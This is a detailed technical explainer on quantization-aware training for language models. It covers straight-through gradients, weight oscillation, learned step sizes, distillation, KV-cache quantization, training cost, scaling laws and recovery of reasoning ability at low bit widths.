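The gradient is zero for clipped values. A weight beyond the end of the grid takes the grid's last value however far out it lies, so moving it slightly has no effect, even on average. The loss gradient therefore can't move a clipped weight back into range, although weight decay or a change of scale can. Nothing is clipped if the scale is set from the largest weight in each group.

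*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the straight-through estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. According to the paper, the estimator is "clearly" biased, and its sign is guaranteed to be right only for a single layer of neurons.

Suppose the loss is lowest when the example weight is exactly 0.3 and has a curvature of 5 there. At the rounded value of 0.4, the gradient is 5 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves the latent weight from 0.31 to 0.26, which rounds to 0.2. This update uses the gradient at the rounded weight, whereas the gradient at the latent weight would have been only 0.05.

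Researchers still debate why training with a false gradient works. *Beyond Shadow Weights* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based only on the rounded weights. If latent weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries on a grid with a step of 0.2, an update of 0.05 has a 25% chance of carrying one across a boundary. A crossing moves the rounded weight by 0.2, so the average movement is 0.05, the same as in ordinary training. Individual rounded weights move rarely and in large jumps, but over millions of weights the rounded model follows the gradient.

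The jumps have a cost, however. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, gradient $g$ and curvature $h$, the bound that Xu and colleagues derive for the expected change in loss becomes, for each weight,

$$-\eta g^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\, h\, s\, |g|$$

In ordinary training, the curvature term shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so a small enough rate ensures progress. Here both terms shrink at the same pace, because a lower rate makes jumps rarer but not smaller. The bound guarantees progress only while $|g|$ exceeds $hs/2$. In the example, $hs/2$ is 5 × 0.2/2 = 0.5, which equals the gradient. Jumping from 0.4 to 0.2 gains nothing because both are equally far from 0.3.

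Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with 2-bit weights. The loss measured at the latent weights rose substantially during training, while the loss at the rounded weights stayed much lower. The latent weights therefore work more like counters that record how close each weight is to its next jump, and they are not necessarily a better model than the rounded ones. Xu and colleagues propose a method that drops the latent weights and updates the codes directly, which reduced peak training memory by up to 26.3% with comparable or better results.

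The assumption that weights are evenly spread is only approximate. It matched the pretrained Qwen model well at 3, 4 and 8 bits but not at 2. QAT also makes the spread less even, because weights tend to collect at the boundaries.

### Oscillating weights

The example weight is now 0.26, which rounds to 0.2, where the gradient is 5 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.5. The next update moves the weight back to 0.31, which rounds to 0.4, and the cycle repeats. This *oscillation* occurs whenever the best value lies between two grid values, because the gradient at each one pushes the weight towards the other.

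Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022) analysed this behaviour in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*. The weight spends more time at the grid value nearer to its best value. If the best value were 0.35, the gradient would be 0.25 at 0.4 and −0.75 at 0.2, so each step up would take three steps to undo. The weight would spend three quarters of its time at 0.4 and one quarter at 0.2, averaging exactly 0.35. But the deployed model has to use one of the two values, and which one depends on when training stops. A lower learning rate makes the latent weight swing less, but the rounded weight still jumps by 0.2 just as often.

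Nagel and colleagues measured the effect of these oscillations in MobileNetV2, a compact image-recognition network, with 3-bit weights. At the end of training, 4.9% of the weights were oscillating between two rounded values, and accuracy was 65.0%. The oscillations had corrupted the running averages in the network's normalization layers, and recomputing those averages raised accuracy to 69.5%. (Language models normally use a type of normalization that keeps no such averages.) Choosing the better of the two values for each oscillating weight raised accuracy further, to 70.1%, so training had not found the best available combination of rounded weights.

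They proposed two remedies. *Dampening* adds a penalty to the loss for the distance between each latent weight and its grid value:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_i (w_i - \hat w_i)^2$$

*Dampening* adds a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, that pulls latent weights away from the boundaries between grid values. The penalty leaves out clipped weights. If it is too strong, it also stops useful moves from one grid value to another. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.01, almost no weights oscillated but accuracy fell to 68.6%, while raising $\lambda$ gradually to 0.001 gave 70.4%. *Freezing* tracks how often each weight reverses direction and, once this passes a threshold, fixes the weight at the value it has taken most often. Tightening the threshold over time gave 70.3% accuracy. Freezing added almost no training time, whereas dampening added about a third.

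Oscillation also affects language models. *TetraJet-v2* (2025), a method for training them in NVFP4, detects oscillation by dividing the distance a rounded weight has travelled by the distance its latent weight has travelled. The ratio is 0.2/0.05 = 4 for the example weight and would be close to 1 for a weight moving steadily in one direction.

Both remedies from 2022 need careful tuning. Yang and Aamodt (2026) avoid this in *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* by reshaping the latent weights after every update. Their method ranks the weights in a matrix and gives each one the value at that rank in a bell curve. This preserves their order but stops them from piling up at a boundary. In language models of up to 610 million parameters, with weights and activations of 2 bits or fewer, the method lowered perplexity by 2.5 on average and added about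 4% to training time. Those models are small and use extremely low precision. Oscillation should do less harm at 4 bits, where the jumps are smaller.

### Learning the range and the step size

The description so far assumes a fixed step size. A small step gives fine resolution but clips large values, while a large step clips fewer values but gives coarser resolution. Early QAT methods set the step size by a rule, and later ones trained it along with the weights.

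*PACT* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a learned range for activations. Image networks of the time used the ReLU activation function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unlimited, so a few large activations could make the grid's steps wider. PACT caps activations at a learned level $\alpha$ and divides the range from 0 to $\alpha$ into equal steps. Each activation above the cap adds its loss gradient to the gradient for $\alpha$, so clipped activations can raise the cap, while a penalty on $\alpha^2$ pulls it down. Activations below the cap add nothing to this gradient, so their rounding errors have no direct influence on $\alpha$.

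Learned Step Size Quantization (LSQ), by Esser and colleagues, takes those errors into account. An unclipped value is $\hat v = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(v/s)$. Differentiating this product with respect to $s$, and treating the slope of rounding as 1, gives two terms. The first is the code itself, $\mathrm{round}(v/s)$, and the second is $s \times (-v/s^2) = -v/s$. A clipped value is just $s$ times the last code, so its derivative is that code:

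$$\frac{\partial \hat v}{\partial s} = \begin{cases} \mathrm{round}(v/s) - v/s & \text{if } q_{\min} < v/s < q_{\max} \\ q_{\min} & \text{if } v/s \le q_{\min} \\ q_{\max} & \text{if } v/s \ge q_{\max} \end{cases}$$

For the weight 0.31 with a step of 0.2, this derivative is 2 − 1.55 = 0.45. Multiplying it by the loss gradient of 0.5 gives 0.225, which is positive, so this weight's contribution is to reduce the step size. Rounding had moved the weight up to 0.4, and a smaller step would lower the loss by bringing that value down. The optimizer adds the contributions of all the values that share the step. An unclipped value has a derivative of at most 0.5 in magnitude, but at 4 bits a value clipped at the top has a derivative of 7, so a few clipped values can have a large effect on the step size.

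Since thousands of values contribute to one step size, its gradient is far too large relative to the weights' gradients. LSQ divides it by $\sqrt{N q_{\max}}$, where $N$ is the number of weights in the layer (or features, for activations). Without this correction, a 2-bit ResNet-18, a standard image network, did not train at the normal learning rate. It reached 64.2% accuracy at a much lower rate, while the network trained with the correction reached 67.6%. PACT had reached 64.4% at 2 bits, and the full-precision network reached 70.5%.

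These methods did not transfer easily to language models, whose outliers carry information. *LLM-QAT* (Liu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2023), the first paper to apply QAT to large language models, found that with any quantizer that clipped outliers, the model began training at a perplexity above 10,000 and struggled to recover. The paper therefore set each scale from the largest value that scale had to cover. This rule loses less precision when groups are small, and current training runs still compute scales directly from the weights. In *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), for instance, the software recomputes the NVFP4 scales from the latent weights in every forward pass.

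### Changing the gradient or the rounding

Two methods from 2026 change this procedure. StableQAT replaces the straight-through estimator, while QUASAR keeps it but changes how latent weights are rounded.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StableQAT*, start from the graph of the rounding function, which is a staircase. Rotated by 45 degrees, the staircase becomes a regular zigzag, and a Fourier series can approximate a zigzag as a sum of smooth waves. They keep only the first wave, rotate it back, and use its slope in the backward pass. With $x = w/s$, the slope is

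$$\frac{1 - c\cos\theta}{1 + c\cos\theta}, \qquad \theta = \pi\,(x + \mathrm{round}(x))$$

Here $c$ sets how sharply the curve follows the staircase. At $c = 0$ the slope is always 1, which is the straight-through estimator. At the default of about 0.93, the slope is 1 at a boundary and about 0.03 at a grid value. A weight of 0.31, close to the boundary at 0.3, keeps 75% of its gradient, while a weight of 0.39 would keep only 4%. As a result, weights close to changing code move almost normally, and weights near a grid value hardly move.

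Chen and colleagues tested StableQAT on a Llama model with one billion parameters and 3-bit weights. After 10 billion training tokens, its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 45.2, compared with 38.9 for ParetoQ, a strong method that uses the straight-through estimator. In a run with 20 billion tokens and a learning rate 20 times as high, the scores were 60.1 and 59.6, and the original 16-bit model scored 60.5. The large gain appeared only in the shorter run with the lower learning rate, where neither model had recovered the original's accuracy. StableQAT may mainly speed up learning, although the two runs differ in too many ways to be sure. It takes no more training time than the straight-through estimator. It probably does not stop oscillation, because its slope is always positive and so never reverses the gradient's direction. Nagel and colleagues found that two earlier methods of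 rescaling the gradient changed the size of oscillations but did not stop them.

In *QUASAR*, Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026) start from the second-order estimate in the previous section, which post-training methods such as GPTQ use once, on a finished model. QUASAR uses a cheap version of it in every training step, choosing the rounded weights $r_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_i h_i\,(r_i - w_i)^2$$

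The factor $h_i$ is a proxy for the curvature, calculated as a running average of the weight's squared gradients, which the Adam optimizer already stores. For each group of weights, QUASAR tries 15 ranges, from the full range down to 30% of it, and clips whatever falls outside. For each range, it assigns the codes and then calculates the scale and offset that minimise the weighted error. It keeps the result with the lowest weighted error. Because the full range is one of the candidates, QUASAR clips outliers only when this lowers the weighted error. The search lengthened a training step by 1.4%.

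The table shows average scores on eight reasoning, coding and long-text benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whose BF16 version scored 68.4.

| Weight format | Best PTQ | Standard QAT | Best earlier QAT method | QUASAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| INT3 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| INT2 | 1.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 34.8 |

The largest gain is 13.3 points, at INT2, but the model still keeps only about half of its original score. At INT4, the choice of method makes little difference, and GPTQ, which involves no training, does slightly better than standard QAT. Most of QUASAR's advantage comes from the search over ranges, and some comes from the curvature weighting.

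QUASAR's theory assumes that rounded weights perform better the closer they stay to the latent ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 2-bit run by Xu and colleagues, in which the latent weights had a higher loss than the rounded ones. The measured gains don't depend on the theory, but they may have a different cause from the one Counathe and colleagues give, especially at 2 bits.

### Training on labels or on a teacher

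The loss in QAT can come from the same kind of data as in ordinary training. The label is then the token that actually comes next in a text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The alternative is *distillation*, in which the original high-precision model acts as a frozen teacher. Both models read the same text, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions, summed over every token $y$ in the vocabulary:

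$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{p_{\text{student}}(y)}$$

The loss is zero only if the quantized student gives each token the same probability that the teacher does. QUASAR and the other QAT methods in the table above used this loss.

For example, suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first one is the label. A student that gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 has the same label loss as the teacher, even though it has swapped the last two. Its KL divergence from the teacher is 0.22, so distillation would correct the swap, whereas training on labels would only push the first probability towards 1.

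Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), at the chip maker NVIDIA, measured the same effect in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*. They trained two NVFP4 copies of a 49-billion-parameter model on about 0.3 billion tokens, one on labels and the other by distillation. The copy trained on labels matched the original's label loss of 0.408 on new text, but its predictions were noticeably different, with a KL divergence from the original of 0.311. The distilled copy had a slightly higher label loss, 0.416, but a divergence of only 0.004.

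The difference matters most for models that went through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. The data for this stage often contains only questions, so developers who want labels must use example answers from an earlier stage. Xin and colleagues did this with AceReason Nemotron, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and code.

| Benchmark | BF16 original | NVFP4, PTQ | NVFP4, QAT on labels | NVFP4, distillation |
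|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 73.0 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 71.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 54.3 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 53.3 |

Training the quantized model on labels was worse than leaving it alone, because the labels pulled it back towards the answers it gave before reinforcement learning. The distilled model was trained on the same texts, but its targets were the final model's predictions. As *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) points out, distillation also spares developers from repeating fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and model merging with a quantized model.

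The choice of text matters less when the targets come from a teacher. Distilling AceReason on code alone gave the same AIME 2025 score as using code and mathematics together. Even training on random tokens left the model about as good as PTQ. Earlier, in LLM-QAT, Liu and colleagues generated the training text with the full-precision model, so that the method would also work for models whose training data is unavailable. They found that this preserved the model's predictions better than using large parts of the original training data. Because a single sampled token is a poor label, they used the teacher's full distribution as the target.

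Training on labels can work as well as training on a teacher's outputs when the original training was simple. Xin and colleagues found no clear difference between the two methods in a vision-language model with only one fine-tuning stage. Labels are also the natural choice when the quantized model has to learn something its teacher can't do.

A low KL divergence does not prove that a model's behaviour has survived quantization. Developers usually measure it on existing text, where one poor prediction does not affect the words that follow. Counathe and colleagues compared NVFP4 copies of Qwen3.5-9B with both weights and activations at 4 bits. The GPTQ copy had a slightly lower divergence than the copy made by standard QAT with distillation (0.029 against 0.033), but it averaged only 39.4 on difficult and long tasks, while the QAT copy averaged 52.6. The PTQ copies often failed to finish long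 answers.

### Quantizing activations and the KV cache

When activations are also low-bit, the software applies fake quantization to the inputs of each matrix multiplication, and the straight-through estimator passes gradients back through the rounding of both weights and activations. Unlike a weight, an activation has no latent copy that training can adjust, because the model recomputes it for every input. Training can only change the weights that produce or use it, or the quantizer. Rounding weights also shifts the activations in later layers, so Song and colleagues consider it insufficient to measure activation ranges once, before training.

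LLM-QAT gives each token's activations their own scale, computed while the model runs, and each channel of weights its own scale. It quantizes the KV cache in a similar way. In use, the model produces keys and values one token at a time, rounds them and stores them with their scale. During training, the whole text is available at once, so the software rounds the keys and values of all tokens in a single pass. Each token then attends to the rounded keys and values of earlier tokens, as it will after deployment.

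The key-value cache is more sensitive to quantization errors than other activations because the model rereads its entries for every later token, so an error stays in use for the rest of the answer. Liu and colleagues' results for LLaMA-7B show how large the effect can be. The scores are average accuracy on eight common-sense benchmarks, where the full-precision model scored 66.2%.

| Bits for weights, activations and KV cache | Best PTQ | LLM-QAT |
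|---|---|---|
| 4, 16, 16 | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| 4, 8, 16 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| 4, 6, 16 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| 4, 8, 8 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| 4, 8, 4 | 43.2 | 60.7 |

Reducing the cache from 8 to 4 bits lowered the score of the best post-training quantization (PTQ) method by 18.6 points, but lowered that of the model trained with quantization by only 3.5. The PTQ methods date from 2022 and 2023, before rotations became common, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

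Developers often leave the parts most sensitive to quantization in higher precision. For Nemotron 3 Nano, Xin and colleagues kept the six attention layers and the layers just before them in BF16, stored the KV cache in 8 bits, and used NVFP4 for the rest. Operations such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, also usually stay in floating point. If the deployed chip can only compute with integers, the simulation has to include integer versions of these operations. Otherwise, the model won't have been trained with their errors.

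## How much accuracy does quantization-aware training recover, and at what cost?

QAT recovers almost no accuracy at 8 bits, because PTQ already works well there. At 2 bits, it often makes an otherwise unusable model usable. Between 2 and 8 bits, its value depends on model size, whether activations and the KV cache are also in low precision, and answer length. The compute required ranges from a few hours on one GPU to a large share of a whole training run.

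### QAT compared with the best PTQ

Esser, McKinstry and colleagues (2025), in *SiLQ*, note that SmoothQuant, a PTQ method, can convert weights, activations and KV cache to 8 bits with no loss in accuracy. Larger models also tolerate 4-bit weights if the activations stay at 16 bits. Okoshi, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantization-Aware Training for Ultra-Low-Bit Reasoning LLMs*, applied GPTQ to three Qwen3 models, with one scale per 128 weights. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 80.5 to 79.2 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 76.8 to 74.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 65.2 to 60.9, even with the better of two PTQ methods. QAT can therefore recover little accuracy in the larger models, which is consistent with its small gain at INT4 in the QUASAR comparison.

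QAT helps more when a model combines 4-bit weights with low-precision activations and cache. Esser and colleagues compared their method, SiLQ, with SpinQuant, the rotation-based PTQ method. The table shows their results for an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. The last two columns give average scores on two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of benchmarks. The second version is harder.

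| Bits for weights, activations and KV cache | Method | Common-sense tests | Leaderboard v1 | Leaderboard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 16, 16 | Original model | 68.5 | 72.1 | 29.9 |
| 4, 8, 8 | SpinQuant | 66.0 | 65.5 | 21.4 |
| 4, 8, 8 | SiLQ | 68.0 | 71.5 | 29.1 |
| 4, 8, 4 | SpinQuant | 63.1 | 56.7 | 14.5 |
| 4, 8, 4 | SiLQ | 67.9 | 70.9 | 29.1 |

The common-sense tests understate how much accuracy post-training quantization (PTQ) loses. With an 8-bit cache, the PTQ method SpinQuant loses 2.5 points on those tests and 8.6 on the harder leaderboard. But Esser and colleagues left out the rotations that a chip has to compute while the model runs, so SpinQuant might do better on hardware that allows them.

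*Right On Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison for 3-bit and 2-bit weights. It tested two PTQ methods (GPTQ and AutoRound) and four QAT methods on nine benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. The QAT methods were EfficientQAT (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2024), the distillation method BitDistiller (2024), ReasoningQAT (Okoshi and colleagues) and the paper's own method, OnQ. All used 16-bit activations and one scale per 128 weights.

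| Qwen3 model and weight bits | BF16 | Better PTQ | EfficientQAT | BitDistiller | ReasoningQAT | OnQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, 3 bits | 67.6 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 47.4 | 57.4 | 60.8 |
| 4B, 3 bits | 79.9 | 72.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| 8B, 3 bits | 81.8 | 76.4 | 65.5 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| 1.7B, 2 bits | 67.6 | 11.8 | 24.9 | 23.4 | 40.8 | 45.2 |
| 4B, 2 bits | 79.9 | 19.7 | 48.3 | 49.5 | 53.3 | 65.0 |
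| 8B, 2 bits | 81.8 | 33.9 | 52.0 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 70.7 |

At 2 bits, every QAT method beats PTQ by a wide margin, but the best one still leaves the 8-billion-parameter model 11 points below BF16. At 3 bits, the choice of QAT method matters more than the choice between QAT and PTQ. EfficientQAT does worse than PTQ at all three sizes. When Zheng and colleagues ran only the first of its two phases to prepare OnQ, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.6 at 3 bits, 10 points more than with the full method. The drop therefore probably comes from the second phase, which trains on ordinary text labels. Label training also hurt AceReason in the previous section.

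The size of QAT's advantage also depends on how well researchers run the PTQ baseline. Okoshi and colleagues reported that 3-bit GPTQ reduced Qwen3-4B's score on LiveCodeBench from 71.2 to 21.2. Zheng and colleagues used the same method, bit width and group size, and measured a fall from 71.7 to 57.0. The starting BF16 scores are nearly identical, so the difference probably comes from how each team calibrated GPTQ or from the answer-length limit, which Okoshi and colleagues reduced from 32,000 to 8,000 tokens for weak models.

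### Reducing the cost of training

Training all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes of memory for the 16-bit latent weights alone, and more for the gradients and optimizer data. EfficientQAT avoids this by never training all the weights at once.

The first phase trains one transformer block (an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it) at a time to make the quantized block reproduce the original block's output. It trains the block's weights, step sizes and zero points, which are integer offsets that let the grid sit off-centre. The second phase fixes the integer codes and trains only the step sizes, this time through the whole model, so that they can correct for interactions between blocks. A restored weight is $s \times (\text{code} - \text{zero point})$, where $s$ is the step size, so its derivative with respect to $s$ is the code minus the zero point.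 This phase doesn't need the straight-through estimator because it involves no rounding.

Each phase uses 4,096 text samples. Chen and colleagues quantized Llama-2-70B to 2 bits in 41 hours on one 80-gigabyte A100 GPU, whereas by their figures LLM-QAT takes 900 GPU-hours. The 70B model's average accuracy on five common-sense tests fell from 72.4% to 69.5%. On Llama-2-7B, the first phase raised accuracy from 40.7% to 59.0%, and the second raised it to 60.1%.

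QuIP#, a more elaborate form of PTQ that rounds several weights together to an entry in a shared codebook, did slightly better at 2 bits, scoring 70.9% on the 70-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues argue that codebooks make a model slower and harder to deploy, so the choice between the methods depends partly on hardware. Common-sense tests need only short answers, and EfficientQAT does much worse on reasoning benchmarks.

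SiLQ trains the whole model but keeps the run short. It combines the straight-through estimator, learned step sizes and distillation from the original model, all described in the previous section. The longest runs had 128,000 steps, each with 128 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, for a total of at most 17 billion tokens. The claim that SiLQ adds less than 0.1% to training compares this total with the number of tokens used to train the original model. That percentage is of little use to someone who wants to quantize a finished model they downloaded, because the full run still takes up to two weeks on eight H100 GPUs, or about 2,700 GPU-hours.

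Much shorter runs already beat PTQ. On the instruction-tuned models, SiLQ overtook SpinQuant after 500 steps, which would take about an hour on the same eight GPUs at the speed Esser and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-parameter model. The rest of the two weeks mainly improves scores on the harder benchmarks, and those scores were still rising when training ended.

SiLQ is also much faster than LLM-QAT, mostly because it trains on existing text instead of text that the model has to generate first. With 96,000 samples each, SiLQ took 1.6 hours and LLM-QAT took 104 hours. SiLQ scored 63.1% on common-sense tests and LLM-QAT scored 61.4%, compared with 64.1% for the original Llama-2-7B.

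Two choices in SiLQ mattered far more than the others. Replacing distillation with ordinary labels lowered the score on the first leaderboard by 5.3 points. Setting the initial activation range from the largest value, instead of a very high percentile, lowered it by 4.7 points. The second result differs from that of LLM-QAT, which reported that clipping activations ruined training, perhaps because SiLQ's 8-bit setting clips only about one activation in 10,000 and then continues to adjust the step size.

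### Predicting the remaining error

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, which appeared at the ICML 2026 conference, measured how the remaining error changes with scale. They ran 268 QAT experiments on models with 74 to 595 million parameters and 10 to 100 billion training tokens. They define the quantization error $\delta$ as the difference in final loss between a model trained with QAT and the same model trained in BF16. Their formula is

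$$\delta = \frac{k\, D^{\gamma_D}\, (\log_2 G)^{\gamma_G}}{N^{\gamma_N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $G$ the number of values that share a scale. The researchers also trained models with only the weights or only the activations at 4 bits, and fitted the formula separately to each case. The last column gives the predicted error for a model with 595 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, with groups of 128 values.

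| Numbers at 4 bits | $k$ | $\gamma_N$ | $\gamma_D$ | $\gamma_G$ | Predicted $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | 0.1582 | 0.2186 | 0.0745 | 0.7779 | 0.057 |
| Weights | 0.2522 | 0.3589 | 0.1610 | 0.3533 | 0.021 |
| Activations | 0.1004 | 0.1816 | 0.0331 | 0.9812 | 0.040 |

For the first row, $D^{0.0745}$ is 6.60, $(\log_2 128)^{0.7779}$ is 4.54 and $N^{0.2186}$ is 82.8. The predicted error is therefore 0.1582 × 6.60 × 4.54 / 82.8 ≈ 0.057, which corresponds to about 6% higher perplexity. Reducing the group size from 128 to 32 would lower the error by 23%.

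The error shrinks with model size and grows with the amount of training data. The exponents imply that training on ten times as much data requires about 2.2 times as many parameters to keep the error constant. But more data still makes the quantized model better overall. In the example, going from 10 to 100 billion tokens increases the error by about 0.009, while the part of the full-precision loss that depends on data falls by about 0.28. The experiments followed the training settings of OLMo 2, so the learning-rate schedule may also explain some of the increase in error, as Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found for PTQ.

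Activations cause more of the error than weights. Much of it comes from the input to the second matrix of each feed-forward layer, which still has large outliers after QAT (a kurtosis of 89, compared with 123 without QAT). Keeping only this input at 8 bits reduced the total error by 20.5% with groups of 32 and by 42.9% with groups of 256, and made weight and activation errors about equal.

The formula correctly predicted the losses of 973-million-parameter models trained on up to 200 billion tokens, but these models are far smaller than commercial ones. The experiments also didn't include *mixture-of-experts* models such as gpt-oss-120b. These have many more weights relative to their activations, so Chen and colleagues think the balance between the two kinds of error may differ.

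### How much of a training run should be QAT?

The scaling-law experiments used QAT from the start of training, but developers usually get better results by training in full precision first. In *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025), Dremov, Grangier and colleagues at Apple investigated when to switch to QAT by training models of 86 million to 2.2 billion parameters with different splits between the two phases. Too little QAT leaves the model poorly adapted to rounding, while too much makes more of the training rely on the straight-through estimator's inaccurate gradients.

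Earlier work had recommended spending 10% of training on QAT. Dremov and colleagues found that the best share grows with the length of training. It depends mainly on the number of training tokens per byte of the quantized model, $S = D/(N \cdot B/8)$, where $B$ is the number of bits per weight. Their fitted formula for the best share simplifies to

$$f = \exp\left(-\frac{6.73}{\ln S}\right)$$

A model with one billion parameters takes up half a billion bytes at 4 bits. Training it on 100 billion tokens gives an $S$ of 200 and a best share of 28%, and training it on a trillion tokens gives an $S$ of 2,000 and a best share of 41%. The formula was off by 9 percentage points on average.

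Following the old 10% rule wastes few tokens at 6 bits, but at 1 bit it can take up to about twice as many tokens as a better split to reach the same loss.

The 41% share and the less than 0.1% that SiLQ needs come from studies with different goals. Dremov and colleagues looked for the lowest possible loss when the total budget is fixed and the quantized model is the only product. Esser and colleagues started from a finished model and looked for the least training that would bring a quantized copy close to it. They also used distillation, which gives the model more information per token than labels do. The SiLQ approach better suits a company that also wants to release a full-precision version, because such a company can't easily give up 41% of its training.

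The Apple team also proposes making the final reduction in the learning rate during QAT. Normally, a developer lowers the rate to finish the full-precision model and then begins QAT, but rounding undoes much of the fine adjustment made at the end of the first phase. Combining the two steps gave better accuracy for the same number of tokens.

Dremov and colleagues reject the formula of Chen and colleagues because its error term grows without limit as data increases, so more training would eventually make the quantized model worse. With the fitted values for the 595-million-parameter example, this would happen at about 280 trillion tokens. That is far beyond any realistic training run for such a small model, so the objection matters more for theory than for planning.

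### Why long reasoning suffers more

*Reasoning models* write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and low-bit rounding hurts this kind of reasoning more than it hurts short answers. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying 3-bit GPTQ to a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its accuracy by 12.8 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but by only 1.0 on WinoGrande and 3.1 on HellaSwag, two common-sense tests.

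One reason is simply that a long answer has more opportunities to go wrong. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the answer, a 500-token answer survives 95% of the time and a 10,000-token answer only 37% of the time. (Real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so this overstates the problem.)

A second reason is that most QAT methods train the quantized model to predict the next token of a fixed, well-written text. After deployment, the model has to continue its own text, errors included, and the longer it writes, the further it gets from anything it saw in training. Zheng and colleagues found that a 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B model often got stuck in loops. After the calibration phase, repetitions made up 6.7% of the first 4,000 tokens of an answer and 21.1% of the tokens after the first 8,000. With the earlier QAT methods, repetition spoiled between 11.4% and 54.0% of the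 answers on MATH-500. The full-precision model had no such errors.

Researchers disagree about which tokens cause the failures. In *ReQAT*, Lee, Lee and colleagues studied models with weights, activations and KV cache all in 4-bit floating point, and found that failures concentrate on tokens the model is nearly certain about, such as digits and mathematical operators. Rounding gives wrong tokens slightly more probability, and random sampling sometimes picks one. But Zheng and colleagues found that large errors in probability were more common in their 2-bit models where the model was uncertain. Both findings may be right, since several continuations are often acceptable where a model is uncertain, while a wrong digit usually spoils a calculation.

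### What helps reasoning models recover

Lv and colleagues compared starting points and training objectives for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model at 3 bits, using average scores over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| BF16 original | 63.6 |
| Round-to-nearest | 10.4 |
| Round-to-nearest, then reinforcement learning | 10.8 |
| Round-to-nearest, then distillation | 55.5 |
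| GPTQ | 52.4 |
| GPTQ, then training on labels | 55.3 |
| GPTQ, then distillation | 56.5 |
| GPTQ, distillation, then reinforcement learning | 58.5 |

GPTQ was a much better starting point than plain rounding, but after distillation the difference was only one point. GPTQ's main benefit was shorter training. Reinforcement learning helped only after distillation, because a badly damaged model almost never produces a correct answer that training could reward. Distillation outperformed label training by a wider margin on Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. When training started from plain rounding, Qwen3-4B ended 21.4 points below BF16 with labels and 9.3 points below with distillation.

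Recovery also depends on the training data. Okoshi and colleagues calibrated a 3-bit Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary web text and got 59.5% on MATH-500. Using a mixture of 80% reasoning text and 20% web text raised the score to 80.2% and lowered common-sense accuracy by only about one point. But recovery may not extend beyond the subjects in the training data. Lv and colleagues trained mostly on mathematics, and their 2-bit Qwen3-4B solved 78.3% of MATH-500 but none of the LiveCodeBench problems, whereas the BF16 model had solved 48.4% of them.

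The evidence for distillation is less clear at 2 bits. Okoshi and colleagues add a second term to the KL loss, the label loss for each token multiplied by the probability that the original model gave that token. Labels to which the original model assigned low probability therefore have little weight. A 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.6% on MATH-500 when trained with the combined loss, 22.8% with the weighted label loss alone, and 2.2% with the KL loss alone. However, Zheng and colleagues trained the same model at 2 bits using only a KL loss on fixed answers and reached 59.0%. The 2.2% score therefore probably came from other details of the training rather than from distillation itself.

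OnQ addresses the problem of unfamiliar text by training the quantized model on answers it generates itself. The original model provides the target probabilities at every position, including those that follow a mistake. The loss combines two directions of KL divergence. Ordinary (forward) KL is better at raising probabilities that are much too low, while reverse KL, which swaps the roles of the original and quantized models, is better at lowering those that are much too high. OnQ weights the two separately for each token.

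A calibrated 2-bit model scored 61.0% on MATH-500 after training on fixed answers and 69.4% after training on the same number of tokens from its own answers. The two runs used different questions, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole gap. The combined loss had a smaller effect, raising the fixed-answer score from 59.0% to 61.0%. With OnQ, only 2.4% of MATH-500 answers failed through repetition. Generating long answers during training is slow, which is why Okoshi and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning.

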